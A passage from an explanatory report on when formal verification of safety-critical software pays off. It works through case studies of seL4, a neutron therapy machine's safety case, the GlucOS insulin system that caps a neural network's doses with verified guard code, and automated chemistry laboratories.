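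CoCon, a verified system for managing academic conferences, failed in a similar way. It was built to keep papers and reviews confidential, and the main proof took only three person-months. But at the second conference that used it, a bug in the unverified web interface exposed confidential information. Huang and colleagues report that 22 of the 32 systems they studied depended on unverified code or tools.

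seL4 has had such bugs too. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed that a program with enough permissions could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. The bug affected every earlier version, including verified configurations. It lay in the handling of the cache, the processor's fast temporary memory, which the proofs assume to be correct. A later release fixed further problems, some of them reported by the AI company Anthropic, after an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

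This suggests that a good proof nearly eliminates the bugs it covers. It reduces the system's overall risk much less if most of that risk lies in the network code, the user interface or the hardware.

### Why most teams still decline

The reasons for not using verification have changed little. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018), a survey of professionals in Europe and North America, lists obstacles identified in earlier studies. One of those studies, a 2009 review of 62 industrial projects, reported high entry costs, doubts about whether the benefits justified them, and poor tools. The practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed in 2025 raised the same problems.

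Their interviews also explain why upkeep costs more than managers expect. Eight of the 29 interviewees complained of unstable proofs, where a slight change to one definition breaks apparently unrelated proofs. Fifteen found it hard to explain their work to people outside the field, including those who decide whether to fund it. Thirteen favored combining proofs with testing or other analysis, which fits the evidence on where bugs survive.

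Training may be less of an obstacle than these answers suggest. Before verifying a British naval system called SHOLIS, engineers took a five-day course and a ten-day course. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had not held back the projects they studied, although researchers did most of the verification in those projects. A company can probably teach its engineers to use a tool in weeks, but it may still need a specialist when a difficult proof fails.

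### A break-even rule

Whether a proof is worth its price depends on the risk it removes. Verification pays when:

```
(p_cheaper - p_proof) × loss  >  cost of writing the proof + cost of maintaining it
```

Here `p_cheaper` is the probability that a serious defect survives the best cheaper method and causes harm during the software's life. `p_proof` is the same probability with a proof, and it is never zero because the requirements may be wrong or the bug may lie outside the verified code. A proof has to be compared with the best cheaper method, as Jones's objection implies.

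The table applies the rule to two invented cases, using illustrative numbers. One is the small core of a drug pump's software that decides each dose, which the manufacturer changes every other year. The other is a research pipeline that a laboratory changes every week. The price of $400 per line is the cost of seL4, including its tools, rounded up. Each repair to the pipeline's proof takes three days at $1,000 a day, in line with the smallest changes to seL4.

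| | Dosing core | Research pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size and period | 500 lines, 10 years | 2,000 lines, 3 years |
| Writing the proof | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Maintaining it | 5 changes at $20,000 = $100,000 | 150 changes at $3,000 = $450,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$300,000** | **$1,250,000** |
| Loss from a serious defect | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Probability with the best cheaper method | 3% | 20% |
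| Probability with a proof | 1% | 5% |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **$400,000** | **$30,000** |

The proof is worth its cost for the dosing core, but only narrowly. If better testing had already cut the risk from 3% to 2%, the proof would avoid only $200,000 of expected loss and would not be worth buying at this price. A cheaper kind of verification could still be worthwhile. If an engineer could check the same property with an SMT solver for $30,000, the check would pay for itself several times over. An Isabelle proof would then be worth buying only if reducing the small remaining risk justified its cost.

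Maintaining the pipeline's proof costs more than twice the entire loss from a serious defect, so the proof would lose money even if it were free to write and prevented a failure that was otherwise certain. The loss from a defect is small because the laboratory has kept its raw data and can repeat the analysis. If doctors used the results to choose treatments, the loss could be many times larger. The laboratory should then freeze the steps that affect patients before verifying them, or the cost of maintaining the proof will keep growing.

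Nobody knows these probabilities to within a percentage point, so it is easier to work backward. Dividing the cost of the proof by the loss from a failure gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the proof. For the dosing core, $300,000 divided by $20 million is 1.5%, so the proof has to lower the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points. Engineers who know the code and its test history can judge whether that is plausible. They also have to put a dollar value on injuries, uncomfortable as that is, because leaving injuries out of the calculation would count them as zero.

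The rule applies to what a team knows before it starts, so a proof that finds no bugs is not necessarily a waste. The analysts at Sizewell B found no major fault, but they could not have known that in advance, and an undetected fault in a reactor's shutdown software could have been catastrophic.

### Spreading the cost over many users

Reuse makes a proof a better investment because each new product adds to the loss the proof can prevent, while the manufacturer writes the proof only once. Suppose the manufacturer puts the same dosing core into five pumps and spends $20,000 per pump checking that the rest of the software meets the proof's assumptions. The total cost rises from $300,000 to $400,000. If each pump carries the same potential loss, the proof now avoids $1 million of expected loss even in the weaker case, where it lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

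Heiser, one of seL4's creators, makes the same point about the kernel, arguing that only a highly reusable product could justify the effort. seL4 now runs in mass-produced electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO and in a system for communication between aircraft and the ground. Proofs can also be reused. Because the main seL4 proof already tied the code to a simple specification, the team could prove the kernel's security properties for a further $78 per line. Vericert, a tool that turns C programs into hardware designs, reuses part of CompCert without having to verify that part again.

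Such reuse is less common than it should be. Huang and colleagues found that teams had abandoned many of the projects first considered for the survey at or soon after completion, because the projects were research exercises. In an updated version of the survey, Huang and colleagues (2026) could confirm that only 21 of the 32 systems they kept were still active. Users also rejected some verified systems because these did not work with existing software.

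A pump manufacturer could still use seL4 without paying for 31 person-years of work, because the kernel and its proofs are open source. The proof of the dose function assumes that no other code overwrites `given`, and seL4 can enforce this by isolating the dosing core from the display and the wireless connection. The manufacturer would have to build the rest of the system, though, because seL4 comes without drivers, a file system or networking. Ready-made components are starting to become available, but Heiser reports that most successful deployments so far have depended on the kernel's creators or on several graduates of their university.

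## A neutron therapy machine: checking that the beam shuts off

The seL4 team verified a whole kernel, but a team at the University of Washington checked only one property of a cancer-treatment machine: that the neutron beam shuts off when the machine's settings stop matching the patient's prescription. The check used about 2,700 lines of models and tools. In *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) wrote that they believed theirs was the first machine-checked safety case for a real system.

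### The machine and its safety rule

The Clinical Neutron Therapy System treats tumors that resist ordinary radiotherapy. A particle accelerator called a cyclotron fires protons at a metal target, which gives off neutrons. Forty steel leaves shape the neutron beam, and a rotating gantry aims it at the patient from any angle. *Neutron Dosimetry and Intensity Modulated Neutron Therapy (IMNT)* (Lehnert, 2026) reports that the machine has treated more than 3,500 patients since 1984. The University of Washington's *UW Medical Cyclotron Facility* page lists it as the only machine in the United States offering this treatment. The hospital's own engineers maintain it and write much of its control software.

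Pernsteiner and colleagues call their property "prescription safety". During treatment, the beam must turn off if any physical setting moves outside the tolerance in the prescription, unless the operator has issued a manual override. The override lets a treatment continue when a faulty sensor raises a false alarm. Therapists position the gantry and the patient's couch by hand and eye (Jacky, *EPICS-Based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine*), so the rule guards against human mistakes as well as mechanical faults.

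Software errors in radiotherapy have killed people. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). Coding errors contributed to the accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes this as unusual, because most computer-related accidents had come from faulty requirements, such as requirements that missed a situation nobody had thought of.

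The Washington engineers blamed such accidents on poor decisions about what computers should control, and they left as little as possible to their main program. Relays and simple controllers can turn the beam off without it, and the machine stays safe if the program crashes. But a program that keeps running and makes a mistake is still dangerous. If the gantry is at the wrong angle, for example, the relays open and cut the cyclotron's power only after the software detects the error. Leveson made a similar point about the industry in 2017, writing that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

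### An earlier specification, checked by eye

The 2016 project was the hospital's second attempt to verify this rule. In the 1990s, its engineers replaced the manufacturer's control program with their own, starting with a specification in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. *A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (Jacky, Risler and colleagues, 2001) reports that the specification took 2,103 lines to describe 410 variables and 105 state transitions. The program had 15,786 lines of C.

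The engineers wrote the safety rule in Z as an invariant requiring the settings to match an approved prescription whenever the beam is on. To prove it, they had to show that the starting state satisfied it and that none of the 105 transitions could break it, which was tedious but feasible. They did most of this by reading the formulas, with a few calculations on paper. They formally verified only one page of the C code, also on paper.

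In *Modelling, Checking and Implementing a Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (1997), Jacky and Patrick judged that no existing tool could check the rule automatically, because it involved long sequences of operations on structured data and numbers. They did try a model checker on one small part, 331 lines of code that exchanged messages with a motion controller. To make the model small enough to check, they replaced each queue of messages with its length and the contents of each message with "valid" or "invalid". The model checker found the errors they had already found on paper, and no others.

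In almost two years, the C program delivered more than 9,000 treatment fields, each a separate setup of the beam, and none was incorrect. Users found ten errors, the most serious of which put wrong doses or treatment counts in the records. The program also crashed 12 times shortly after the beam turned off, and by 2001 the engineers had not found out why.

Ten errors in 15,786 lines is about 0.6 per thousand, compared with 2.1 per thousand in the department's earlier treatment-planning program. Jacky and colleagues attributed the lower rate partly to formal methods. The comparison is weak, though, because the two programs did different jobs and only the newer one had automated tests.

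In 2015 the hospital replaced the C program with one built in EPICS, a toolkit that laboratories use to control scientific instruments. Experienced EPICS developers had advised against relying on EPICS for safety. The Z specification still described what the software should do, but the engineers now had to show that completely different code met it.

### One argument built from different kinds of evidence

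No single tool could check the whole machine, which combines software, relays, motors and computers whose code the engineers could not inspect. The team therefore traced the steps by which a wrong gantry angle shuts off the beam and asked what evidence it could get for each step. The programmable logic controller in the table is a simple industrial computer between the software and the cyclotron's hardware.

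| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor and its computer report the angle correctly | Expert review |
| The network delivers the message | Expert review |
| The control software sends "beam off" if the angle is out of tolerance | Proof by an SMT solver |
| That signal goes to the right relay in the logic controller | Custom checker |
| Opening that relay switches off the right output | Custom checker |
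| That output opens a hardwired relay, which cuts the cyclotron's power | Expert review of the circuit diagram |

The team then described the machine in Alloy, a modeling language whose analyzer searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size. They labeled each component's property with the tool that had to confirm it. A program called the safety case checker ran all the tools and recorded which succeeded. It then used Alloy to search for any sequence of up to ten events in which the confirmed properties held but the beam stayed on when it should have shut off. If a tool failed, the search could no longer assume that tool's property, and Alloy could usually find a sequence in which the beam stayed on.

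A model that contradicts itself passes every check of this kind, because it allows no sequences of events at all. To rule this out, the team had Alloy produce three normal treatments. In one, the settings stayed in tolerance and the beam stayed on. In another, a setting drifted but the operator overrode the shutoff. In the third, a setting drifted and the beam shut off. Each check took seconds, although the model had roughly 2^2800 possible states.

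The most powerful tool was the verifier for the control software. An EPICS program resembles a spreadsheet. It consists of records, which can each hold a value and a formula, and links that pass values between them. The full language lets a program rewrite its own links while it runs, which would make it very hard to verify. The hospital's engineers had already banned this, along with most other features, to keep their code easy to review. The remaining subset had no loops and a finite number of states. The verifier could therefore turn the response to any event into one formula and have an SMT solver check it for every possible input, without bounding the search.

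The custom checkers were much simpler. One checked that every link in the program pointed to an existing record. Another treated the logic controller's program as a wiring diagram and confirmed that every path from the power source to a given output passed through a given relay. The four custom tools totaled 1,964 lines, and one took less than a day to build and connect.

### The gantry-angle bug

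The gantry sensor reads from −0.5 to 360.5 degrees, so the same position can appear as 0 or 360. The software had to treat those two readings as equal. It accepted an angle if either of two comparisons succeeded, with a tolerance of 1 degree:

```
|prescribed - measured| <= tolerance
or
|prescribed - (360 - measured)| <= tolerance
```

The first comparison is correct. The second was written for the case where the prescription is 0 and the sensor reads 360, and there it correctly gives a difference of 0. But it also accepts any two angles equally far from 180 degrees.

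| Prescribed | Measured | Actual error | First comparison | Second comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 360° | 0° | 360 | 0 | Accepted, correctly |
| 160° | 170° | 10° | 10 | 30 | Rejected, correctly |
| 160° | 200° | 40° | 40 | 0 | Accepted, wrongly |
| 90° | 270° | 180° | 180 | 0 | Accepted, wrongly |

In the last row, the beam would enter the patient from the opposite side. A correct second comparison would be `|360 - |prescribed - measured|| <= tolerance`. For 160 and 200 degrees, the left side is 320, so the software would reject the angle.

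The hospital's engineers found this bug first, early in the new program's first production run. They told the researchers only that it involved the gantry angle. When the researchers finished that part of the safety case, the verifier failed to prove the property and produced a prescribed angle and a measured angle that the software wrongly accepted. The researchers traced the cause, confirmed it with the engineers and applied their fix. The whole safety case then passed.

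The follow-up paper *Automatic Formal Verification for EPICS* (Jacky, Banerian and colleagues, 2017) gives another counterexample, with a prescription of 312 degrees and a reading of 48. It presents the bug as one that the verifier found after reviews, unit tests and system tests had missed it, and doesn't mention that the engineers had already discovered it. The verifier's result still has some value, since the researchers had known only roughly where to look. The verifier would have caught the bug before the production run if the team had finished this part of the work sooner.

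Random testing could have found the same bug with less effort. If a test generator picks both angles at random in whole degrees, about one pair in 120 triggers the bug, so 500 random pairs would expose it about 98% of the time. The tester would need a correct rule for when two angles match, as the verification did. If the researchers had copied the program's formula into the property, the proof would have succeeded and the bug would have remained.

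### What else the team found

The verifier also reported an error that would have appeared only after the engineers installed a corrected version of a software library. The machine's software used a library function that keeps part of a list and sets the rest to zero. According to the documentation, a request for positions 2 to 5 should keep all four values, but the installed version kept only the first three. The hospital's code worked only with this faulty behavior, and the verifier reported the error because it followed the documentation. With a corrected library, several calculations would have gone wrong, including one that tells the logic controller to shut off the beam. The engineers had not known about this, but by 2017 they had changed their code and upgraded safely, as Jacky and colleagues report.

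The link checker flagged 59 references to records it could not find. Three were serious, because a misspelled name would have kept the operator from learning of certain errors. Three more were harmless leftovers from deleted code, and the other 53 pointed to records on another computer and only needed a label. The code specific to this check was only 57 lines long, so the three serious bugs probably took less effort to find than any others in the project.

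Alloy exposed a gap in the argument. The first version of the model did not state that the network delivers every message, and Alloy produced a sequence in which a lost message left the beam on. The team added the assumption and supported it with expert review. But this assumption conflicts with the 1999 design, which the engineers had intended to be safe even if messages didn't arrive. Each computer was supposed to detect when another stopped communicating and make its own equipment safe. That safeguard might not detect a single lost message on a connection that otherwise works, so the assumption deserves more scrutiny than a signed statement provides.

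The team also found a mistake in its own model, which gave the logic controller a separate relay for gantry and couch errors. When the researchers needed that relay's number to run a checker, they discovered that the relay did not exist, because the control software combines those errors itself. The lead engineer audited the model for accuracy, but the team found this error because it had to tie every claim to a real component.

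### What stayed unproved

Half of the steps in the first table rely on expert review. The experts wrote a document stating what they had inspected and why it supported the property, and a simple program checked that the document existed. Nobody proved anything about the sensors, the hardwired relays or the original manufacturer's embedded computers, which the engineers treated as black boxes. The safety case checker treats a signed document and a mathematical proof the same, so a person still has to judge whether each piece of evidence is good enough.

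The system-level argument also covers only scenarios of up to ten events. The team chose that limit because it included every treatment scenario it knew of, but the analysis would miss a failure that needs eleven. The proof about the control software has no such limit and covers every input and every starting state.

That proof depends on the verifier handling EPICS programs as the real EPICS software does, and the library problem had already shown that the two could differ. In that case the verifier raised an alarm about code that worked, but a difference could also make it approve code that fails on the machine, which would be worse. The researchers later wrote a precise description of their part of EPICS in the proof assistant Coq and compared it with the real software on more than 20 million small random programs. They found dozens of differences, mostly caused by their own misreadings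 of the manual, and none affected the therapy program. This was strong testing, but it did not prove that EPICS or the verifier is correct.

The property leaves out other ways to harm a patient. The beam can satisfy the property and still deliver the wrong prescription. The property also doesn't cover the total dose, which is measured by separate hardware.

### Why the work stayed small

The engineers had made the code unusually easy to verify before the researchers arrived. The software at a proton therapy center in Boston, about 250,000 lines of C, was harder to start from. Near, Milicevic and colleagues (2011), in *A Lightweight Code Analysis and its Role in Evaluation*, checked that opening the treatment room door during a session would insert a metal stop into the beam. People who knew the system supplied 12 facts, so the tool had to examine only 1,026 lines. But people still had to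 judge 20 conditions, such as whether a library call succeeds.

They found no bugs but noticed that the software wrote to its log before inserting the beam stop, so a full disk might have kept the stop out. They recommended reversing the order, which would remove the problem without a formal proof. Separate safety hardware also backed up the software.

The Washington team also checked only one property and built on existing tools, including Alloy and an SMT solver. The researchers had a 200-page requirements document, the old Z specification, and access to engineers who could tell them which properties mattered and correct their misunderstandings. A company starting without these would have much more work to do.

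The 2,700 lines are therefore a poor measure of the effort. Pernsteiner and colleagues do not report how many hours they spent, but Jacky (2023) calls the verification a multi-year project in a mailing-list discussion, *EPICS Software Supply Chain Risk Management (SSCRM)*. Upkeep should take less work than for seL4, because the tools search for proofs automatically and an engineer can rerun the complete check in less than an hour after a small change. A change to the machine's design could still require a new model, and new code would have to avoid the banned features.

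The hospital has since upgraded the control system for a more precise form of treatment, which it first gave in October 2022, according to Lehnert. Unless someone updated the safety case and ran it again, its results apply to an earlier version of the machine.

Verification was probably worth it here. The rule was exact, a violation could injure someone permanently, and the work exposed a dangerous upgrade and three broken warnings. A team with a similar machine should first trace the steps that shut off the beam, then check for broken references and run random tests against the rule. An SMT solver is a sensible next step if the code is as simple as this hospital's. A team with a program like the one in Boston would do better to shorten and simplify the code that stops the beam before trying to prove anything about it.

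## An insulin delivery system: proving the limits around a learned model

Insulin already under a patient's skin keeps acting for hours after the pump is turned off, whereas turning off a neutron beam stops the radiation at once. Software that doses insulin therefore has to prevent an overdose and can't rely on a shutoff to stop one. Some of the most promising dosing software uses neural networks, which are hard to verify, so one team instead verified a small amount of code around the network.

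### Why an overdose is hard to reverse

About 8.4 million people have type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the pancreas stops making insulin. Most cells need insulin to take up glucose from the blood, so patients inject a synthetic version. An overdose can kill within hours, and too little insulin can kill within days. The recommended range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dl). Lower levels, called hypoglycemia, can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, while higher levels damage the heart, kidneys and eyes over years.

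In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, software calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it without waiting for the patient. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, compare this to driving a car with an accelerator but no brakes. The pump can add insulin but cannot remove it, and each dose takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect and stays active for three to five hours. If glucose falls too low, the software can stop the pump and let glucose from the liver slowly raise the level. For a faster recovery, the patient has to eat sugar.

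Because of these delays, software that waits for glucose to rise after a meal doses too late to prevent a peak. Predicting the meal lets the software dose in time, but if the patient doesn't eat, the extra insulin may cause hypoglycemia.

*GlucOS*, by Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, describes an iPhone app that lets a neural network propose insulin doses and limits them with simple, verified code. The paper first appeared in 2024, and a mobile-computing conference published it in June 2026. They found no existing automated system that used a deep neural network. The reason is that the network's decisions are hard to explain and a mistake could be fatal. Hand-written rules can be hard to check too. The main dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches.

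### How GlucOS limits the network

Every five minutes, the app sends recent glucose readings and doses to both the network and a much simpler controller. The simple controller reacts only to measured glucose and to insulin that has not yet taken effect. Each proposes a pump rate for the next 30 minutes. The app then adds up how much more insulin the network has ordered than the simple controller would have over the past three hours, and limits that lead. Simplified, with every quantity in units of insulin, the rule is:

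```
limit_dose(network, simple, ahead, max_ahead):
    extra = network - simple
    room = max_ahead - ahead
    if extra > room:
        extra = room
    return simple + extra
```

This closely resembles the corrected dose function for the drug pump. The real code also converts between doses and pump rates and limits how far the network can fall behind.

The maximum lead is three hours' worth of background insulin, the insulin a patient needs even without eating. Suppose a patient needs 1 unit an hour, so the maximum lead is 3 units, and the network is already 2 units ahead. For the next half hour, the simple controller proposes 0.5 units and the network proposes 4. The network can add only 1 more unit to the simple controller's 0.5, so the pump delivers 1.5.

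The rule relies on the idea that every correct dosing method should deliver about the same total insulin over a full cycle of digestion, because the food determines how much the patient needs. A good network improves on the simple controller mainly by delivering insulin earlier. If it predicts a meal that never comes, the liver's continuing supply of glucose can use up the surplus insulin over about three hours.

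That argument shows that the harm is limited, but Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version of the paper that a wrong prediction might still lead to low glucose. Another function therefore sets the background insulin rate to zero whenever current or predicted glucose reaches a shutoff threshold.

An error between the app and the pump can still change a correct dose. The pump driver, which turns commands into low-level messages, has 14,500 lines of code. If it sent a 3-unit command twice, the patient would receive 6 units. The team placed a runtime monitor, which is code that checks actions while the system runs, between the driver and the pump. It compares every insulin message with the command the app issued, and after any mismatch it rejects further commands and switches to manual dosing. If the driver drops a command to cancel a dose, the monitor sends the cancellation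 itself.

To test the monitor, the team attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands. The monitor caught every manipulation, though the test covered only the kinds of tampering the team had thought of. It also raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

### Checking the patient against the model

The simple controller depends on an estimate of insulin sensitivity, which is how far one unit lowers the patient's glucose. Exercise can change this quickly. If a jogger becomes twice as sensitive, an ordinary dose lowers glucose twice as far, and a correctly calculated limit may be too high. GlucOS therefore compares its calculations with the sensor every five minutes, using a rule the team calls a "biological invariant":

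```
calculated change - actual change <= 30 mg/dl, over 30 minutes
```

If glucose should have fallen by 15 but fell by 50, the difference is 35, and the app stops delivering insulin. Delivery resumes if the difference returns to normal within two hours. Otherwise the app alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing. The app does nothing when glucose is higher than calculated, since the patient may have eaten and high glucose is less urgent.

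Unlike an ordinary invariant, this rule can fail while the software works correctly. In 90 days of one user's data from 2024, it failed 9.0% of the time. It failed for at least 30 minutes on 49 occasions, but never for longer than 65 minutes, so it never forced the app to switch to manual dosing. The team reviewed one week by hand and traced all five violations to exercise. These figures may reflect a slightly different rule, because the 2024 version of the paper set the threshold at 30 mg/dl per hour.

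### What the team proved

The team used Dafny to verify 31 properties of eight functions. These functions deliver single and continuous doses, limit the network, and check the biological rule. The properties require, for example, that the background rate is never negative or above the maximum in the settings, and that small automatic doses are at least 4.2 minutes apart.

The biological rule was harder to verify because it concerns the patient's actual glucose, while the app has only sensor readings. The team represented actual glucose with a ghost variable, which exists only in the proof. They assumed that sensor readings are within 10% of the true value and that the pump's dose records are within 1%. They then proved that if the readings pass the app's check, the true values satisfy the biological rule.

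The check assumes the largest possible fall in glucose by multiplying the older reading by 1.1 and the newer one by 0.9. Two equal readings of 160 become 176 and 144, an apparent fall of 32. The app may therefore stop insulin when glucose is steady, which is usually safer than continuing it when glucose is falling.

Verification exposed nine bugs, seven of which let the app issue commands with invalid values. For example, a user could enter a negative dose, or give a background rate the same start and end time, which could make the program divide by zero. One of the nine was a function that needed more postconditions, which seems more like a gap in the specification than an error in the code. The team found no bugs in the core algorithms, including the simple controller.

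Fonseca and colleagues also found most bugs in verified systems where the verified code meets the rest of the system. Tests that take less effort than proofs would probably have caught most of the bugs in GlucOS. A property-based test that tried zeros, negative numbers and reversed times would have been a good start. The GlucOS team does not report how long the proofs took.

Several proofs also assume that the inputs are valid, that stored data is intact, and that no other software orders single doses. The proof of the limit on the network assumes that the limits suit the patient. If someone enters twice the correct background rate, the code will correctly enforce a limit twice as high as it should be.

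### The hand-made copy

The proofs apply to a Dafny program, but the phone runs a program written in Swift, Apple's main language for iPhone apps. No automatic translator exists between the two languages, so the team translated the Swift code into Dafny by hand, fixed the bugs there, and copied the corrections back into Swift. To reduce mistakes, they translated line by line, kept the same names, and wrote unit tests for each function in both languages.

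A single slip, such as typing `<` instead of `<=`, could make the app faulty even though the proof is correct. Even a line-by-line copy may handle numbers differently, because Dafny's standard real numbers are exact while Swift normally rounds decimals. Bentley's proof of binary search failed for a similar reason. The two versions can also diverge further over time, since nothing forces a programmer who edits the Swift code to update the Dafny code.

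Better testing could narrow this gap with little effort. Much as the radiotherapy researchers did for EPICS, a team could run both versions of each dosing function on millions of random inputs, compare the results, and repeat the comparison after every change.

### Tests on virtual patients and real people

The team tested the limits on 21 virtual patients in a simulator. They first ran a well-behaved network, then multiplied its doses by ten.

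| Dosing method | Average time between 70 and 180 mg/dl |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 82.48% |
| Network without limits | 88.44% |
| Network with limits | 86.84% |
| Tenfold overdose without limits | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose with limits | 78.22% |

Without limits, the overdose kept every virtual patient constantly in hypoglycemia, which would probably have killed a real person. With limits, the faulty network did about four percentage points worse than the simple controller alone, and the good network did about four points better. Using a network with limits is therefore worthwhile if good behavior is much more common than bad.

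The averages don't show how much of the remaining 22% was hypoglycemia. The team tested a tenfold overdose, which is an obvious attack, but not subtler ones, such as a network that stays just inside its limits and doses at the worst moments. They also could not test the biological rule in simulation, because existing simulators do not model changes in a patient's physiology.

Only one person has used the full closed loop. The paper calls him Bob, and UC Davis Health's *With AI, a new 'metabolic watchdog' takes diabetes care* (2025) identifies him as Samuel King, who co-wrote the paper. He started with the simple controller in November 2023 and added the network in January 2024. During one week with the network, his time in range rose from 96.3% to 97.2%, and his time in hypoglycemia fell from 0.67% to zero. The app used the network's command 39.9% of the time and the simple controller's 27.1%,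 and the two agreed the rest of the time.

One week of data from one person is too little to show that the network helped or that the system is safe. In a public review in MobiSys' *Accepted Papers* (2026), Matthai Philipose of Microsoft noted that Bob was highly motivated and technically skilled, and that his use of the system was exempt from full ethics review. By July 2025, Bob had replaced the network with hand-written rules similar to those in OpenAPS.

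Six students with diabetes used only the app's alerts, which project the recent glucose trend 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, their average time in hypoglycemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. This result is encouraging for the alerts but is no evidence for the dosing proofs, because the app never controlled the students' insulin.

### Trying to prove that glucose stays safe

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the patient's glucose itself stays in a safe range, which requires a mathematical model of the patient as well as the controller. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) models the patient with equations that describe how insulin and glucose move through the body. Its controller is deliberately simple and chooses one of five insulin rates based on the latest glucose reading.

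The researchers used reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach. An ordinary simulation follows one patient from one starting point, such as a glucose level of 140. Reachability analysis starts with a range, here 120 to 160, and calculates a band that contains every possible result five minutes later. If the band includes readings that require different insulin rates, the program splits it and follows each part. It later merges parts that represent the same point in time, because their number would otherwise grow too quickly.

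The analysis covered 12 hours after a meal containing 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, with sensor errors of up to 10 mg/dl. Each run took about four to five minutes. With the first set of insulin rates, the band never fell below 70 but rose above 300, a level that can lead to a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Simulated glucose never reached 300, so the band may have been too wide. With a second set of rates, the band stayed between 70 and 300. Neither set passed the last test, which required glucose to stay between 70 and 180 during the final two hours, when the patient would wake up.

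These results hold for one published set of patient values. The model leaves out exercise and the hormone glucagon, which raises glucose. The researchers also replaced its digestion equations with simpler curves without proving a bound on the difference. They note that a faulty or badly calibrated sensor can be wrong by much more than the assumed 10 mg/dl, which matters for GlucOS too because its proof depends on a similar assumption.

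The most serious obstacle is that insulin sensitivity varies from person to person, and within one person it changes with weight, activity and growth. A proof for an average patient may be useless for someone else, while a model broad enough to include everyone may produce a band too wide to prove anything.

Kushner and colleagues describe an attempt to solve this by fitting a separate model to each of nearly 50 patients, using about 40 nights of data per patient. The researchers then calculated the highest and lowest glucose each patient could reach with a given controller. The range narrowed to safe levels for some patients but not others, although adjusting the controller could help. This is a useful way to choose a patient's settings, but the models covered only nights and might not hold during a run or a fever.

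Kushner and colleagues doubt that any algorithm could guarantee that a patient never becomes hypoglycemic with current insulin and sensors. A meal, exercise or a sensor error can push glucose out of range before the controller can respond. A realistic specification therefore has to state what the patient eats and does. Kushner and colleagues concluded that formal methods had "remained mostly irrelevant" to the development of these systems.

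Searching for failures has been more practical than proving their absence. In one study that Kushner and colleagues review, a program varied meals, doses and sensor errors in simulations and found violations of three of the six properties it tested, including one in which glucose rose above 300. Chen and colleagues report a similar search on the unmodified software of a controller that patients had already used in trials. It found patterns of sensor error that could keep the pump from shutting off when it should. A search that finds no violations doesn't prove there are none, but a counterexample gives engineers something specific to fix before a trial.

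GlucOS also relies on assumptions about the patient, since its simple controller contains a model of how insulin works. But the app keeps checking the model against sensor readings and stops insulin when the two diverge too far. Because the body changes from hour to hour, this is probably a better use of the model than a proof that assumes the model stays correct.

### When to verify the guard

Verifying the code around a learned model makes most sense when a simple rule can limit the harm. An insulin dose is a single number, so a program can cap it without checking whether the network's prediction was right. The output of a network that reads scans has no similar number to cap, and a wrong diagnosis can do harm even if the software presents it cautiously. Evidence that such a network is safe has to come from clinical studies or from proofs about the network itself.

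The system also needs a safe alternative when the guard overrides the network. GlucOS can fall back on the simple controller or a manual background rate, neither of which uses the network. Every command must pass through the guard, and the limits must leave the network enough room to be useful.

Verifying a guard can be cheap because the guard is small. The team describes the code that limits doses as 25 lines long. At the $400 per line used earlier for a dosing core, verifying it would cost $10,000, while verifying all 5,100 lines of the app's trusted base would cost about $2 million. The proof also still holds when the network changes, so Bob could replace his network with hand-written rules without anyone proving the limit again.

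The alerts originally ran in a separate app that received data over the internet. After a participant lost the connection while canoeing, the team moved the alerts into the main app. This made them more reliable but added code to the trusted base, which should stay small because everything else depends on it.

Verification was probably worth it for the dose limit and the shutoff rule, because both are short and exact and guard against an error nobody can undo. The case is weaker for the settings functions, where ordinary tests would probably have found most of the bugs. A team building a similar system should test invalid inputs first, then verify the limit and check that the proved code matches the code that runs. It would still need clinical trials to show that the limits are right for patients.

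## Automated laboratories: checking commands before instruments run them

In a closed-loop laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software plans an experiment, robots run it, and the results determine the next one. The Hein Lab, a chemistry group at the University of British Columbia, measures solubility this way. A robot arm carries a vial of powder between instruments, a pump adds a little solvent, and software analyzes images of the vial. The cycle repeats until the powder dissolves.

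A guard can check each command before a machine carries it out, as in GlucOS. Mistakes in a laboratory usually damage equipment or waste samples and time, although some chemicals can also injure people. Laboratory software changes much more often than an insulin pump's because researchers rewrite their scripts for new experiments, and many of them are not trained programmers.

### What goes wrong

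Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues, in *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset*, recorded the commands sent to the Hein Lab's instruments over three months. Of the 25 runs they supervised, 12 were joystick sessions and 13 were automated experiments. Three runs ended in crashes, all of them automated experiments. In two of the crashes, a robot arm and the front door of a powder-dosing device collided. In the third, an arm hit a syringe pump. Another run stopped early because a researcher had chosen the wrong gripper configuration.

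Some failures occur when a command arrives while an instrument is in the wrong state. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that a dosing device's glass door has broken because a programmer left out the command to open it.

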